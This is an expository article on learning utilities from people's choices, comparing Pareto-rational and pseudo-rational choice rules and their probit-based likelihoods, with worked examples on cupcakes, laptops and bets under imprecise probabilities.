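# Learning utilities from inconsistent choices: why a rational-choice likelihood gives biased results, and what the pseudo-rational likelihood changes

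## What is being learned, and from which observations?

Preference learning is a part of machine learning and statistics that infers what a person values from their choices. The data may be clicks in a web shop, purchases, or answers to questions such as "which of these two do you like better?". A program uses these data to estimate one or more utilities, which are functions that give better options higher numbers. It can then predict later choices or act on the person's behalf. Utilities can't be observed directly, so every such program needs a rule that links them to choices. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, present nine models that differ mainly in this rule and note that similar techniques help to train large language models from human feedback.

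One of their examples is a woman called Alice, who picks among cupcakes and attends to both taste and softness. With invented scores, four cupcakes might compare like this in her eyes:

| Cupcake | Taste | Softness |
|---|---|---|
| Almond | 9 | 2 |
| Banana | 3 | 8 |
| Cocoa | 5 | 5 |
| Date | 4 | 1 |

### Preferences and the utilities that represent them

Suppose first that Alice cares only about taste. She prefers almond to cocoa, cocoa to date, and date to banana. Economists treat such a ranking as a relation between pairs of options and write x ≻ y for "x is strictly better than y". They call the relation consistent if it has two properties:

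- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then y ≻ x does not hold.
- Negative transitivity: if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Put the other way round, whenever x ≻ y, any third option z must lose to x or beat y, or both.

Transitivity (if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z) follows from asymmetry and negative transitivity. If x ≻ y, negative transitivity implies that x ≻ z or z ≻ y. If y ≻ z as well, asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z.

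A utility u represents the relation if x ≻ y holds exactly when u(x) > u(y). On a finite set of options, such a utility exists if and only if the relation is asymmetric and negatively transitive (infinite sets need further conditions). A utility implies both properties because "greater than" has them among numbers. Conversely, if the relation has both properties, the number of options that each option beats is a utility. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has the higher number. If neither beats the other, negative transitivity implies that they beat exactly the same options, so their numbers are equal. For Alice's taste, the numbers are almond 3, cocoa 2, date 1 and banana 0.

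These counts represent the same preference as the taste scores of 9, 5, 4 and 3. The numbers 1000, 7, 6.9 and −2 would too. Any increasing transformation of a utility leaves every comparison unchanged, so we can learn only the order of the utilities from error-free choices, not the distances between them. A result such as "cocoa has utility 5" therefore has no meaning on its own.

Real choosers violate negative transitivity more easily than the other property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of 1000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so no cup is better than the next. Negative transitivity would then imply that the first cup is not better than the final one, but a person who dislikes sugar prefers the first.

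Using two criteria leads to the same failure even when the senses are perfect. Suppose Alice calls one cupcake better than another only if it is both tastier and softer, in which case it dominates the other. Almond dominates date. Banana is softer but less tasty than both, so it is incomparable with each of them, meaning that neither cupcake in the pair dominates the other. This violates negative transitivity, which requires that almond dominate banana or banana dominate date. The relation is still asymmetric and transitive, but no single utility can represent it. A pair of utilities can, one for taste and one for softness.

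### Menus and chosen sets

Much of the available data records choices from menus rather than comparisons of pairs. A menu, written A, is the set of options in front of the chooser on one occasion. The chosen set, C(A), contains the one or more options she keeps, and she rejects the rest. A choice function assigns a chosen set to every possible menu. A program learns from the chosen sets for some menus and has to predict them for others.

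In Benavoli and Azzimonti's version of the example, the cupcakes differ only in their amount of butter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice keeps 0.25 and 0.5 from the menu {0, 0.25, 0.5}, all three from {0.4, 0.5, 0.6}, and only 0.2 from {0, 0.1, 0.2}. Her rejection of the butterless cupcake in the first menu means that she prefers at least one of the others to it. She does not have to say whether that is 0.25, 0.5 or both, which makes the format easier for her but leaves the analyst more to infer.

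The options that she keeps are harder to interpret than the ones that she rejects. Economists have traditionally taken a chosen set with two members to mean that she is indifferent between them and would accept either. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, based an experiment on this interpretation. He analysed the answers of 138 participants, who each saw 50 menus of two to four options and could tick as many options as they liked. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for payment. Participants who had ticked everything on that menu received a random item from it, so an indifferent person lost nothing by ticking everything, but a person with a favourite risked getting something she liked less.

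Participants could tick more than one item. They ticked both items on 16% of the two-item menus, at least two items on 54% of the three-item menus, and at least two on 71% of the four-item menus. A survey that accepts only one answer per question loses this information. Still, the argument for the payment rule assumes that each participant has a single ranking, possibly with ties. Someone torn between a bookshop card and a restaurant card might also tick both, so two ticks alone do not establish indifference.

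The other reading is that the two options are incomparable. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) give the example of a buyer who keeps two laptops. She may keep both because one is faster and the other lighter, or because she does not yet know whether she will run simulations or do everyday office work, and so does not know her own utility. Their model covers both situations by giving the buyer several utilities.

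An observer cannot tell indifference from incomparability using one menu, but can sometimes do so by adding a second. Suppose Alice keeps both almond and banana, and the baker then slightly improves the almond cupcake, to 9.1 for taste and 2.1 for softness. If a single utility had ranked the two equal, she would now strictly prefer the improved almond and reject banana. If they were incomparable, she would still keep both, because the improved almond is still far less soft than banana. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, developed a general theory of this kind of inference. They relaxed a standard consistency axiom and showed that an observer may be able to tell the two states apart from choices alone. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies their method to choosers whose picks vary at random.

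### A likelihood for one comparison

Unlike Alice so far, real people make mistakes and contradict themselves when they choose. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, starts from the observation that the same person judges the same pair of things differently on different occasions. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of a handwriting specimen, for example, varies from one look to the next, and he defined the scale of quality so that this variation follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Each time the judge compares two specimens, they pick the one that seems better at that moment and are not allowed to answer "equal".

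The modern version of this idea is the probit likelihood. A likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed choices for given utilities. For one pair of options the probit likelihood is

P(x ≻ y | u) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ is a positive number that sets how error-prone the chooser is. Take the Alice who cares only about taste and let σ = 1. Cocoa scores 5 and date 4, so she picks cocoa over date with probability Φ(1), about 0.84, and makes the wrong pick about one time in six. Between cocoa and banana the gap is 2, and the probability of a correct pick rises to Φ(2), about 0.98.

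When σ is large, each of Alice's picks is close to a coin toss. At σ = 10, for example, she picks cocoa over date with probability 0.54. As σ goes to zero, the probability that she picks x goes to 1 if u(x) is the higher utility and to 0 if it is the lower, so she becomes the error-free chooser. In that limit, if she picks cocoa over date on Monday and date over cocoa on Tuesday, no utility function gives both picks a probability above zero. With any positive σ, the model can treat one of the picks as an error.

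*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) brought this likelihood into the kind of model discussed here. It divides the difference in utility by √2·σ instead of σ because each option has its own independent normal error with standard deviation σ, and the difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ. The same factor appears as 1.4142 in the simplest case of Thurstone's law. In the tutorial's formula, σ already includes this factor.

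Under the probit likelihood, error rates depend on the gap u(x) − u(y), so we can also learn the sizes of the gaps between utilities, but only relative to σ, since multiplying all utilities and σ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. A gap measures how reliably the chooser tells two options apart. We can interpret it as a measure of how much better one option is only if we accept the normal curve as a description of her errors, and Thurstone himself called his scale an artificial construct.

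### From choices to a distribution over utilities

Bayesian inference combines the likelihood with what the analyst assumed beforehand. A small example shows its four steps. Suppose only two utilities are possible: in the first, cocoa is better than date by 1, and in the second, date is better than cocoa by 1. Let σ = 1.

1. The prior is the probability of each utility before any data. Say one half each.
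2. The likelihood gives the probability of the data under each utility. Alice picks cocoa over date twice. If errors are independent, the first utility gives this 0.84 × 0.84, about 0.71, and the second 0.16 × 0.16, about 0.025.
3. The posterior is the probability of each utility after the data. It is proportional to prior times likelihood, so the first utility now has probability 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.025), about 0.97.
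4. Prediction averages over the posterior. The probability that Alice picks cocoa a third time is 0.97 × 0.84 + 0.03 × 0.16, about 0.82.

Real problems allow infinitely many utilities, so the prior has to be a distribution over functions. A Gaussian process is one such distribution, in which the function's values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly those values correlate. A common kernel for the butter example is exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length that the analyst chooses or estimates. The utilities of two recipes have correlation 0.61 if the recipes are ℓ apart, and about 0.01 if they are 3ℓ apart. Using this prior therefore means assuming that similar recipes are about equally good, but not that utility follows a straight line or any other fixed formula. If there are several utilities, each gets its own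 Gaussian process.

This assumption of smoothness lets a program draw conclusions about pairs that are not in its data. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with an invented utility for Alice over room temperatures, which has three separate peaks. After 19 error-free comparisons, none of which involved 18 °C, the posterior did not settle whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, the posterior probability that she does was approximately 1, although the data still did not include that pair.

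### The theory inside the likelihood

The likelihood in a Bayesian model is an assumption, just as the prior is, although people usually call only the prior subjective. The likelihood is the more specific assumption because it describes how the chooser decides. The probit likelihood assumes that Alice has one utility and that she makes an independent error at each comparison, and either assumption may be false.

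A second experiment with room temperatures shows how a wrong assumption about errors can distort the estimated utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew one error for each temperature and kept it fixed across all comparisons, as if drafts in the house made certain temperatures feel better or worse than they should. They generated 80 comparisons and fitted two models, one of which allowed for shared errors and was therefore correct by construction. The other, the probit model, assumes that errors are independent across comparisons, so it treated the shared errors as part of Alice's taste. Its estimate of the utility was wrong and its stated uncertainty was too small, so a user who saw only the output would have had little reason to doubt it.

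*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau et al., 2022) drops the other half of the theory, that one utility ranks everything, and uses a model that permits violations of transitivity. When the data are menus and the sets chosen from them, the analyst must also assume a rule for how people choose when their criteria disagree. If Alice judges cupcakes by taste and softness, she might keep every cupcake that no other dominates, which is Pareto-rational choice, or only those that are best on at least one criterion, which is pseudo-rational choice. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Bayes' rule doesn't protect against this, because the posterior gives the relative probabilities of different utilities on the assumption that the choice rule is right. If Alice follows a different rule, the program will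 fit her choices by adjusting its estimate of what she values, since it can't adjust anything else.

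## What makes choices Pareto-rational or pseudo-rational?

Benavoli and Azzimonti define Pareto-rational and pseudo-rational choice for any menu A and any finite list of utilities u₁, …, u_d:

- Pareto-rational choice keeps an option x unless some option y on the menu dominates it, meaning that u_k(y) > u_k(x) for every k.
- Pseudo-rational choice keeps x only if x is best on the menu by at least one utility. In symbols, C(A) = ⋃ₖ argmax_{x∈A} u_k(x), where argmax stands for the options with the highest value of u_k and ⋃ₖ pools them over all the utilities.

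The rules give different results on a menu of three options, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.4, 0.4), where each pair lists an option's first and second utilities.

| Option | First utility | Second utility | Does the Pareto rule keep it? | Does the pseudo-rational rule keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| b | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | no |

Option a has the top score on the first utility and b has the top score on the second, so nothing dominates either of them. Nothing dominates c either, because it is better than a on the second utility and better than b on the first. The Pareto rule therefore keeps all three. The pseudo-rational rule rejects c because it is not best on either utility. An option that nothing dominates but that is best on no single utility is a compromise option. The cocoa cupcake, with 5 for taste and 5 for softness, is a compromise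 option when the other options are almond (9 and 2) and banana (3 and 8).

For the same utilities, the Pareto rule keeps every option that the pseudo-rational rule keeps, because an option that is best by some utility can't be dominated. On a menu of two options, the rules always agree, because one option fails to be best by any utility exactly when the other beats it on all of them. The rules can differ only when there are at least three options and at least two utilities.

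Both rules use only the order of the options within each utility. If c were (0.99, 0.99), nearly matching a on the first utility and b on the second, the pseudo-rational rule would still reject it.

### Is it sensible to reject a compromise?

Which rule is appropriate depends on what the chosen set is for. Suppose the buyer who does not yet know whether she will use her laptop for simulations or office work has three options: a is the best for simulations, b is the best for office work, and c is mediocre at both. If she is drawing up a shortlist and will know her job before she pays, c does not belong on the list, because a better laptop will be available whichever job she gets. This holds even if c scores 0.99 for both jobs. *Combining two choice functions and enforcing natural properties* (Wilson, 2020) considers the same two rules for a program that has only partial information about someone's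 ranking. It calls the options that survive the pseudo-rational rule "possibly optimal" and those that survive the Pareto rule "undominated". The first name suits the shortlist, since the buyer wants every laptop that may turn out to be the best.

If she has to buy today, c is a hedge because it gives her 0.4 in either job, whereas a may give her 0. For the same reason, she would be foolish to refuse a laptop that gave her 0.99 in either job. Keeping c also makes sense when both utilities matter at once, as they do when Alice tastes the cupcake and feels its texture in the same bite. To reject c in favor of a, we would have to argue that gaining 0.6 on one utility makes up for losing 0.4 on the other, and the Pareto rule doesn't compare gains and losses across utilities.

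An observer cannot learn from either rule's choices from this menu whether c is a poor compromise or an excellent one, because error-free choices reveal only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Suppose the first utility has weight w and the second 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. Then a scores w, b scores 1 − w and c scores 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so c loses under every weighting. Taking the square root of every original score keeps the order the same but moves c to about (0.63, 0.63). With equal weights, c now beats a and b by 0.63 to 0.5.

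### Three conditions on chosen sets

An observer can use three conditions to check whether a chooser follows one of the rules. They refer only to which options the chooser keeps from each menu. In the formulas, ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ gives the options common to two sets, and ∪ combines two sets. The examples use a diner choosing among fish, steak and chicken, a menu from Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*.

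- Chernoff: if A′ ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ A′ ⊆ C(A′). Whatever she keeps from a menu, she also keeps from any smaller menu that still contains it. The diner violates this if she orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak.
- Expansion: C(A) ∩ C(A′) ⊆ C(A ∪ A′). Whatever she keeps from each of two menus, she also keeps when someone merges them. She violates this if steak is acceptable to her beside fish, and acceptable beside chicken, but not when all three are available.
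- Aizerman: if C(A) ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, then C(A′) ⊆ C(A). Removing rejected options never brings another rejected option back. She violates this if she keeps only steak from the full menu but, once the fish has run out, keeps both steak and chicken.

The last pattern can arise when the diner prefers steak to fish and fish to chicken, but has no preference between steak and chicken. Only fish rules out chicken, so chicken becomes acceptable again when fish is removed. Her strict preferences are not transitive, so her choices violate the Aizerman condition.

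Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, brought together the theorems that link these conditions to the two rules:

- Some finite list of utilities reproduces a choice function by the Pareto rule if and only if the function satisfies Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman.
- Some finite list of utilities reproduces it by the pseudo-rational rule if and only if it satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman.

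Moulin wrote that none of his main results was original. In *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, Stewart (2020) also credits a 1981 paper by Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski with the theorem on pseudo-rational choice.

Both rules satisfy the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions. For Chernoff, if nothing on a menu dominates x, then nothing on a part of that menu does, and if x is best by some utility on the whole menu, it is also best by that utility on the part. For Aizerman, suppose the Pareto rule rejects x from A. Then some option dominates x. That option may itself be dominated, but on a finite menu the chain ends at an undominated option y, which also dominates x. Since y is in C(A), removing only rejected options leaves y on the menu, so x is still rejected. Under the pseudo-rational rule, the best options by each utility are all in C(A), so they also remain, and a rejected x is still not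 best by any utility.

Pareto-rational choice satisfies expansion, the condition that an option chosen from both A and A′ is also chosen from the merged menu. If nothing in A or A′ dominates x, then nothing in the merged menu does. Pseudo-rational choice can violate expansion. Suppose the first utility ranks three options a, c, b from best to worst, and the second ranks them b, c, a. From {a, c} a pseudo-rational chooser keeps both, because a is best by the first utility and c is best by the second. From {b, c} she also keeps both, because c is best by the first and b is best by the second. From {a, b, c} she keeps only a and b, because c is not best by either utility.

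The converse, that Chernoff and Aizerman suffice for pseudo-rational choice, requires us to construct utilities from the choices. We can do this by peeling. Start with all the options, remove any one that the chooser keeps, and rank it first. Then remove any one that she keeps from the remainder, rank it second, and continue until nothing is left. Each way of peeling produces one ranking, and each ranking is a utility. Two steps show that these utilities reproduce her choices from any menu S:

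1. Take any ranking and let x be its highest member of S. When x came off, all of S was still present, so the chooser kept x from a larger menu. By Chernoff she keeps it from S. No ranking therefore puts forward an option that she rejects.
2. Take any x that she keeps from S. Peel off options outside S for as long as she keeps any. Once everything she keeps from the remainder R lies inside S, Aizerman implies that C(S) ⊆ C(R). So x is in C(R), and we can peel it next, which makes it the highest member of S in that ranking.

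*Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves the result by a similar construction. In the example, peeling yields four rankings: a-b-c, a-c-b, b-a-c and b-c-a. Two of these, a-c-b and b-c-a, are the original utilities, and the other two are redundant.

Moulin's theorems imply that the pseudo-rational rule can generate every choice function that the Pareto rule can, because all of these functions satisfy Chernoff and Aizerman. The pseudo-rational rule usually needs different utilities, though, and more of them. For example, someone who keeps all of a, b and c fits the Pareto rule with two utilities, and also fits the pseudo-rational rule if we add a third utility by which c is best. The reverse does not hold, because a chooser who breaks Expansion does not fit the Pareto rule with any number of utilities.

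### What pairs reveal

Because Pareto-rational choice satisfies both Chernoff and Expansion, a Pareto-rational chooser's choices from pairs determine what she keeps from any menu. If she keeps x from a menu, then by Chernoff she keeps it from each pair {x, y} on that menu. Conversely, if she keeps x from each of those pairs, then by Expansion she keeps it from their union, which is the whole menu. A pseudo-rational chooser's pairwise choices don't always determine her choices from larger menus. In the example, she keeps both members of every pair but rejects c when all three options are present.

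Incomparability is not transitive. Banana is incomparable with both almond and date, yet almond dominates date. Under both rules, Alice keeps both cupcakes when the menu is banana and either of the others, but keeps only almond when the menu is almond and date. If a program treated "Alice kept both" as "Alice likes them equally", it would infer that almond equals banana and banana equals date, which contradicts her rejecting date in favour of almond.

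By contrast, a chooser with a single utility keeps or rejects equally good options together. The economist Amartya Sen stated this as property β: if she keeps both x and y from a menu, then from any menu that adds options to the first, she keeps both or neither. Stewart reports that the Chernoff condition and β together characterise choice by a single ranking that allows ties. Alice breaks β when the baker adds a slightly improved almond cupcake to a menu of almond and banana, because she then rejects the old almond but keeps banana. Bradley does not count breaking β as a flaw, arguing that the condition makes sense only when someone judges everything on one scale.

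### Path independence

A shopper in a web shop rarely sees all the goods at once. She looks at one page, keeps a few items in mind, and compares them with what she liked on the next. It would be awkward if her final selection depended on how the shop happened to split its stock into pages. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the condition that rules this out:

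C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

Choosing from two menus separately and then from the options kept must give the same result as choosing from both menus combined. The pseudo-rational chooser meets this condition, because she ends up with a and b whichever pair she sees first. If she sees a and c first, she keeps both, then rejects c when b is added. If she sees a and b first, she keeps both, then rejects c when it is added. For the diner who violates Aizerman, the result depends on how the dishes are offered. When the waiter offers her steak and fish, she keeps steak, and when he then adds chicken, she keeps steak and chicken. If he had offered all three dishes at once, she would have kept only steak.

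Path independence is equivalent to Chernoff and Aizerman together, and so to pseudo-rational choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, describe it as the usual minimal requirement of rationality and note that both Pareto-rational and pseudo-rational choices satisfy it on finite sets. "Pseudo" refers to the absence of Expansion, without which no single relation between pairs of options can account for the choices, and does not imply that the choices are irrational. Whether a rational chooser needs such a relation is disputed, mostly among people who study decisions under uncertainty.

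### Maximality and E-admissibility

In that field the options are bets, whose value depends on the true state of the world. The chooser knows how much she values each outcome but can't commit to one probability for each state, so she uses a set of probability distributions over the states. Each distribution gives every bet an expected utility, so it has the same role as taste or softness does for Alice. The Pareto rule then becomes maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, and the pseudo-rational rule becomes E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974.

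As defined in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a bet is maximal if, for each rival, some probability in the set makes the bet at least as good as that rival. This probability may differ from rival to rival. A bet is E-admissible if a single probability in the set makes it at least as good as every rival.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers of our menu in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Bet a pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, b pays the reverse, and c pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. c has a higher expected utility than a if this probability is below 0.4, and a higher expected utility than b if it is above 0.6. No bet is worse than another across the whole range, so maximality permits all three. But at every probability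 either a or b has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so c is never the best of the three and E-admissibility excludes it. Γ-maximin, a third and cautious rule, selects the bet with the highest minimum expected utility. That minimum is 0.25 for a and b and 0.4 for c, so Γ-maximin selects only c.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends the exclusion with an example in which two politicians must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course above a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal above leaving at once. Tony's ranking is the reverse. They value the outcomes alike and disagree only about probabilities. On a scale where each man's favourite option scores 1 and his least favourite 0, the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both. Levi calls such an option second worst. Any probability consistent with what the two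 agree on is a weighted average of theirs, and under every such average one of the extreme options does better than the phased withdrawal. Maximality would still allow them to choose the phased withdrawal jointly, which Levi regards as lowering the standards of rational choice too far.

His position leads to another failure of Expansion, which he accepts. George and Tony may choose the phased withdrawal if the only alternative is to stay the course, and also if the only alternative is to leave at once, but not if both alternatives are available. Bradley, who argues for maximality over E-admissibility, counts Expansion among the conditions that a reasonable choice rule should satisfy. He reasons that if you would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, you should choose steak when all three are on the menu. The example is more persuasive than it should be because it suggests that steak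 is the better option in both comparisons, whereas the phased withdrawal is only permissible in each, and for opposite reasons.

Levi's side can also point out that tossing a fair coin between a and b has an expected utility of 0.5 in either state, which is more than c offers in either. If this gamble is on the menu, even maximality rejects c. According to a theorem of Walley's that Schervish and colleagues restate, the two rules always agree if the menu contains every such mixture and the set of probabilities is convex (it contains all weighted averages of its members) and closed (it includes its own boundary). Bradley answers that someone choosing from a menu need not care how an option would fare on a larger one. That is fair if mixtures are unavailable, but a person who can pick a or b can usually toss a coin to decide between them. However, the coin argument relies on expected utilities,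 so it doesn't work when we know only the order in which each utility ranks the options.

Bradley grants that maximality may be too permissive, using the example of a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays slightly more than £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. Most people would find the second bet absurd, but the first does not dominate it, because the second pays more if the coin is certain to land heads. E-admissibility also permits the second bet, since it is the best one available in that case.

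Formal results do not settle which rule is better. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives a set of conditions for each rule that only that rule satisfies. Schervish and colleagues point to one practical advantage of E-admissibility. Some sets of probabilities that differ only in which boundary points they include lead to the same choices under maximality but different choices under E-admissibility. Under E-admissibility, choices from menus of three or more options can therefore reveal something about the chooser's beliefs that no pairwise comparison would.

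Levi's argument does not support every rejection under the pseudo-rational rule. He requires that if two probabilities are permissible, all weighted averages of them are too. He would therefore permit a compromise that scores 0.6 with both George and Tony, because it is best under equal weights. Schervish, Seidenfeld and their co-author Joseph Kadane accept E-admissibility but not this requirement, so they would permit the compromise in some cases and not in others. A pseudo-rational chooser with just two utilities rejects it whether it scores 0.6 or 0.99. To make her behave as Levi recommends, we would have to give her a further utility for every weighting of the original two.

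## How do the two likelihoods turn choices into utilities?

The Pareto and pseudo-rational rules leave no room for mistakes. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore replace each "is better than" in them with a probability from the probit likelihood. The building block is the probability that option x beats option y on the k-th utility:

bₖ(x, y) = Φ((uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)) / σ)

The normal curve is symmetric, so bₖ(y, x) = 1 − bₖ(x, y). Both likelihoods combine these numbers through multiplication and subtraction from 1.

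### The rational likelihood

Suppose Alice keeps the set C(A) from a menu A and rejects the rest, R(A). If she follows the Pareto rule, her utilities must meet two conditions:

- No kept option dominates another kept option.
- For each rejected option, at least one kept option dominates it.

The two conditions also imply, without stating it, that no rejected option dominates a kept one. If a rejected y dominated a kept x, then by the second condition some kept z would dominate y and therefore x, which the first condition forbids. Apart from ties, the only chosen set on any menu that meets both conditions is the one the Pareto rule selects.

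The tutorial has a slip in its wording before equation 5.1, where o "is not dominated by" v if the smallest of the differences uᵢ(o) − uᵢ(v) is positive. If the smallest difference is positive, o is better than v on every utility, so the formula means that o dominates v. The equations that follow use the formula in this sense.

To allow for errors, we turn each condition into a factor. For two kept options x and y, the product ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y) is the probability that x beats y on every utility. Since x and y cannot dominate each other at the same time, the probability that neither dominates the other is

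1 − ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y) − ∏ₖ bₖ(y, x)

We can call this the kept-pair factor. The rejection factor, for a rejected option y, takes three steps:

1. The probability that a particular kept option x dominates y is ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y).
2. The probability that none of the kept options dominates y is the product of 1 − ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y) over all kept x.
3. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 minus that product.

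The rational likelihood, equation 5.5 of the tutorial, multiplies the kept-pair factors for all pairs in C(A) by the rejection factors for all options in R(A):

∏_{x,y ∈ C(A)} [1 − ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y) − ∏ₖ bₖ(y, x)] × ∏_{y ∈ R(A)} [1 − ∏_{x ∈ C(A)} (1 − ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y))]

The first product counts each pair once. If there are several menus, we multiply their likelihoods, because choices from different menus are independent in the model once the utilities are fixed. As σ goes to zero, every bₖ goes to 0 or 1, and the likelihood goes to 1 if the chosen set is the one the Pareto rule selects and to 0 otherwise.

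The rejection factor doesn't specify which kept option dominates a rejected one, because Alice never says. This makes large menus harder to learn from. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a Pareto-rational chooser with two utilities, who chose from menus of three or five options. Their estimates improved when they went from 50 to 150 choices, but were less precise for menus of five, where more options could have dominated each rejected one.

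One of the tutorial's examples applies the formula to a mistaken choice. Four options have the utilities (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.2), (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5), and σ = 1. Alice keeps options 1 and 2 from the menu {1, 2, 3}, as the Pareto rule requires. From {1, 2, 4} she keeps only option 1, although nothing on the menu dominates option 2.

- On the first menu, option 1 dominates option 2 with probability 0.54 × 0.42, about 0.23, and option 2 dominates option 1 with probability 0.46 × 0.58, about 0.27. The kept-pair factor is therefore about 0.51. Options 1 and 2 both lead option 3 by a wide margin, so its rejection factor is 0.94. The product is 0.48.
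- On the second menu, there is only one kept option, which has to dominate both of the others. The probabilities are 0.23 for option 2 and 0.52 for option 4, and their product is 0.12.

Together the two choices have probability 0.057. They conflict with these particular utilities, as the tutorial points out, and no other utilities would produce both choices without an error. Since Alice keeps option 2 from {1, 2, 3}, the Chernoff condition requires her to keep it from {1, 2}. But since she rejects options 2 and 4 from {1, 2, 4}, the Aizerman condition requires her to reject option 2 from {1, 2}. Only a model with a positive σ can therefore learn from such data.

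### The pseudo-rational likelihood

Equation 5.9 of the tutorial has the same kept-pair factor but a different rejection factor. For a rejected option y it is

∏ₖ [1 − ∏_{x ∈ C(A)} bₖ(y, x)]

The inner product is the probability that y beats all the kept options on utility k. One minus this is the probability that at least one kept option beats y on that utility. The outer product is the probability that this happens on every utility, though a different kept option may beat y on each one.

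We can compare the two rejection factors by treating each comparison on each utility as an independent random event:

- The rational factor is the probability that *some* kept option beats y on *every* utility.
- The pseudo-rational factor is the probability that on *every* utility *some* kept option beats y.

The pseudo-rational event occurs whenever the rational event does, and sometimes when it does not. So for the same utilities, σ and data, the pseudo-rational likelihood is never smaller than the rational one. Similarly, if one pupil in a class passed every exam, then every exam has a pupil who passed it, but every exam can have a pupil who passed it even if no single pupil passed them all.

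The two likelihoods are equal if Alice keeps only one option, because "some kept option" can then only mean that one. They are equal if she rejects nothing, because there are then no rejection factors. They are also equal if there is only one utility. In every other case with positive σ, the pseudo-rational likelihood is strictly larger.

Some kinds of data therefore cannot distinguish the two likelihoods. On a menu of two options, Alice either keeps one or rejects none, so the two likelihoods always give the same value. These values are also proper probabilities in this case. Alice keeps only x with probability ∏ₖ bₖ(x, y), only y with probability ∏ₖ bₖ(y, x), and both with the remaining probability, so the three add up to 1. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes a more general version of this format for training agents by feedback.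 An expert compares two recorded runs of an agent and may answer that they are incomparable, and the probability of each answer depends only on the differences between the runs' utilities. The formulas for a pair are one way to specify that dependence.

Data in which everybody keeps exactly one option also cannot distinguish the two likelihoods, however long the menus are. With a single utility, both reduce to a product of ordinary probit terms, one for each rejected option. Benavoli and Azzimonti used such a dataset on travel between Montreal and Toronto, where each person took one of up to four modes of transport. The choice model and the simpler probit model both predicted 90% of the held-out trips correctly.

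### Both likelihoods on the same choices

The tutorial's next example separates the two likelihoods. Again σ = 1, and the options are:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 |

Alice keeps options 1 and 2 from both the menu {1, 2, 3} and the menu {1, 2, 4}. Option 3 is a compromise option, which a pseudo-rational chooser with these utilities would reject but a rational one would not. Options 1 and 2 both dominate option 4, so both kinds of chooser would reject it.

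The factor for the kept pair is the same throughout. Options 1 and 2 differ by 1.7 on each utility, in opposite directions. Each dominates the other with probability 0.955 × 0.045, or about 0.043, so the probability that neither dominates is 0.915.

For option 3, the rejection factors differ a great deal:

- Rational: option 1 leads option 3 by 1.2 on the first utility and trails by 0.5 on the second, so it dominates option 3 with probability 0.885 × 0.309, about 0.273. By symmetry the same holds for option 2. At least one of them dominates option 3 with probability 1 − 0.727², about 0.472.
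- Pseudo-rational: on the first utility, option 3 beats option 1 with probability 0.115 and option 2 with probability 0.691. It beats both with probability 0.080, so some kept option beats it with probability 0.920. The second utility gives the same number, and 0.920² is about 0.847.

Each kept option leads option 4 by 2.2 on one utility and by 0.5 on the other. Each therefore dominates option 4 with probability 0.986 × 0.691, about 0.682, so the rational factor is 1 − 0.318², about 0.899. The pseudo-rational factor is 0.991, because option 4 has almost no chance of beating both kept options on either utility.

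Multiplying each rejection factor by 0.915 gives the likelihoods:

| Menu | Rational | Pseudo-rational |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.431 | 0.775 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 0.822 | 0.907 |
| Both choices together | 0.355 | 0.703 |

These match the tutorial's values of 0.43, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.91, apart from rounding, but the tutorial gives the pseudo-rational product as 0.71, which should be 0.70. The data are about twice as probable under the pseudo-rational likelihood, and most of the difference comes from option 3.

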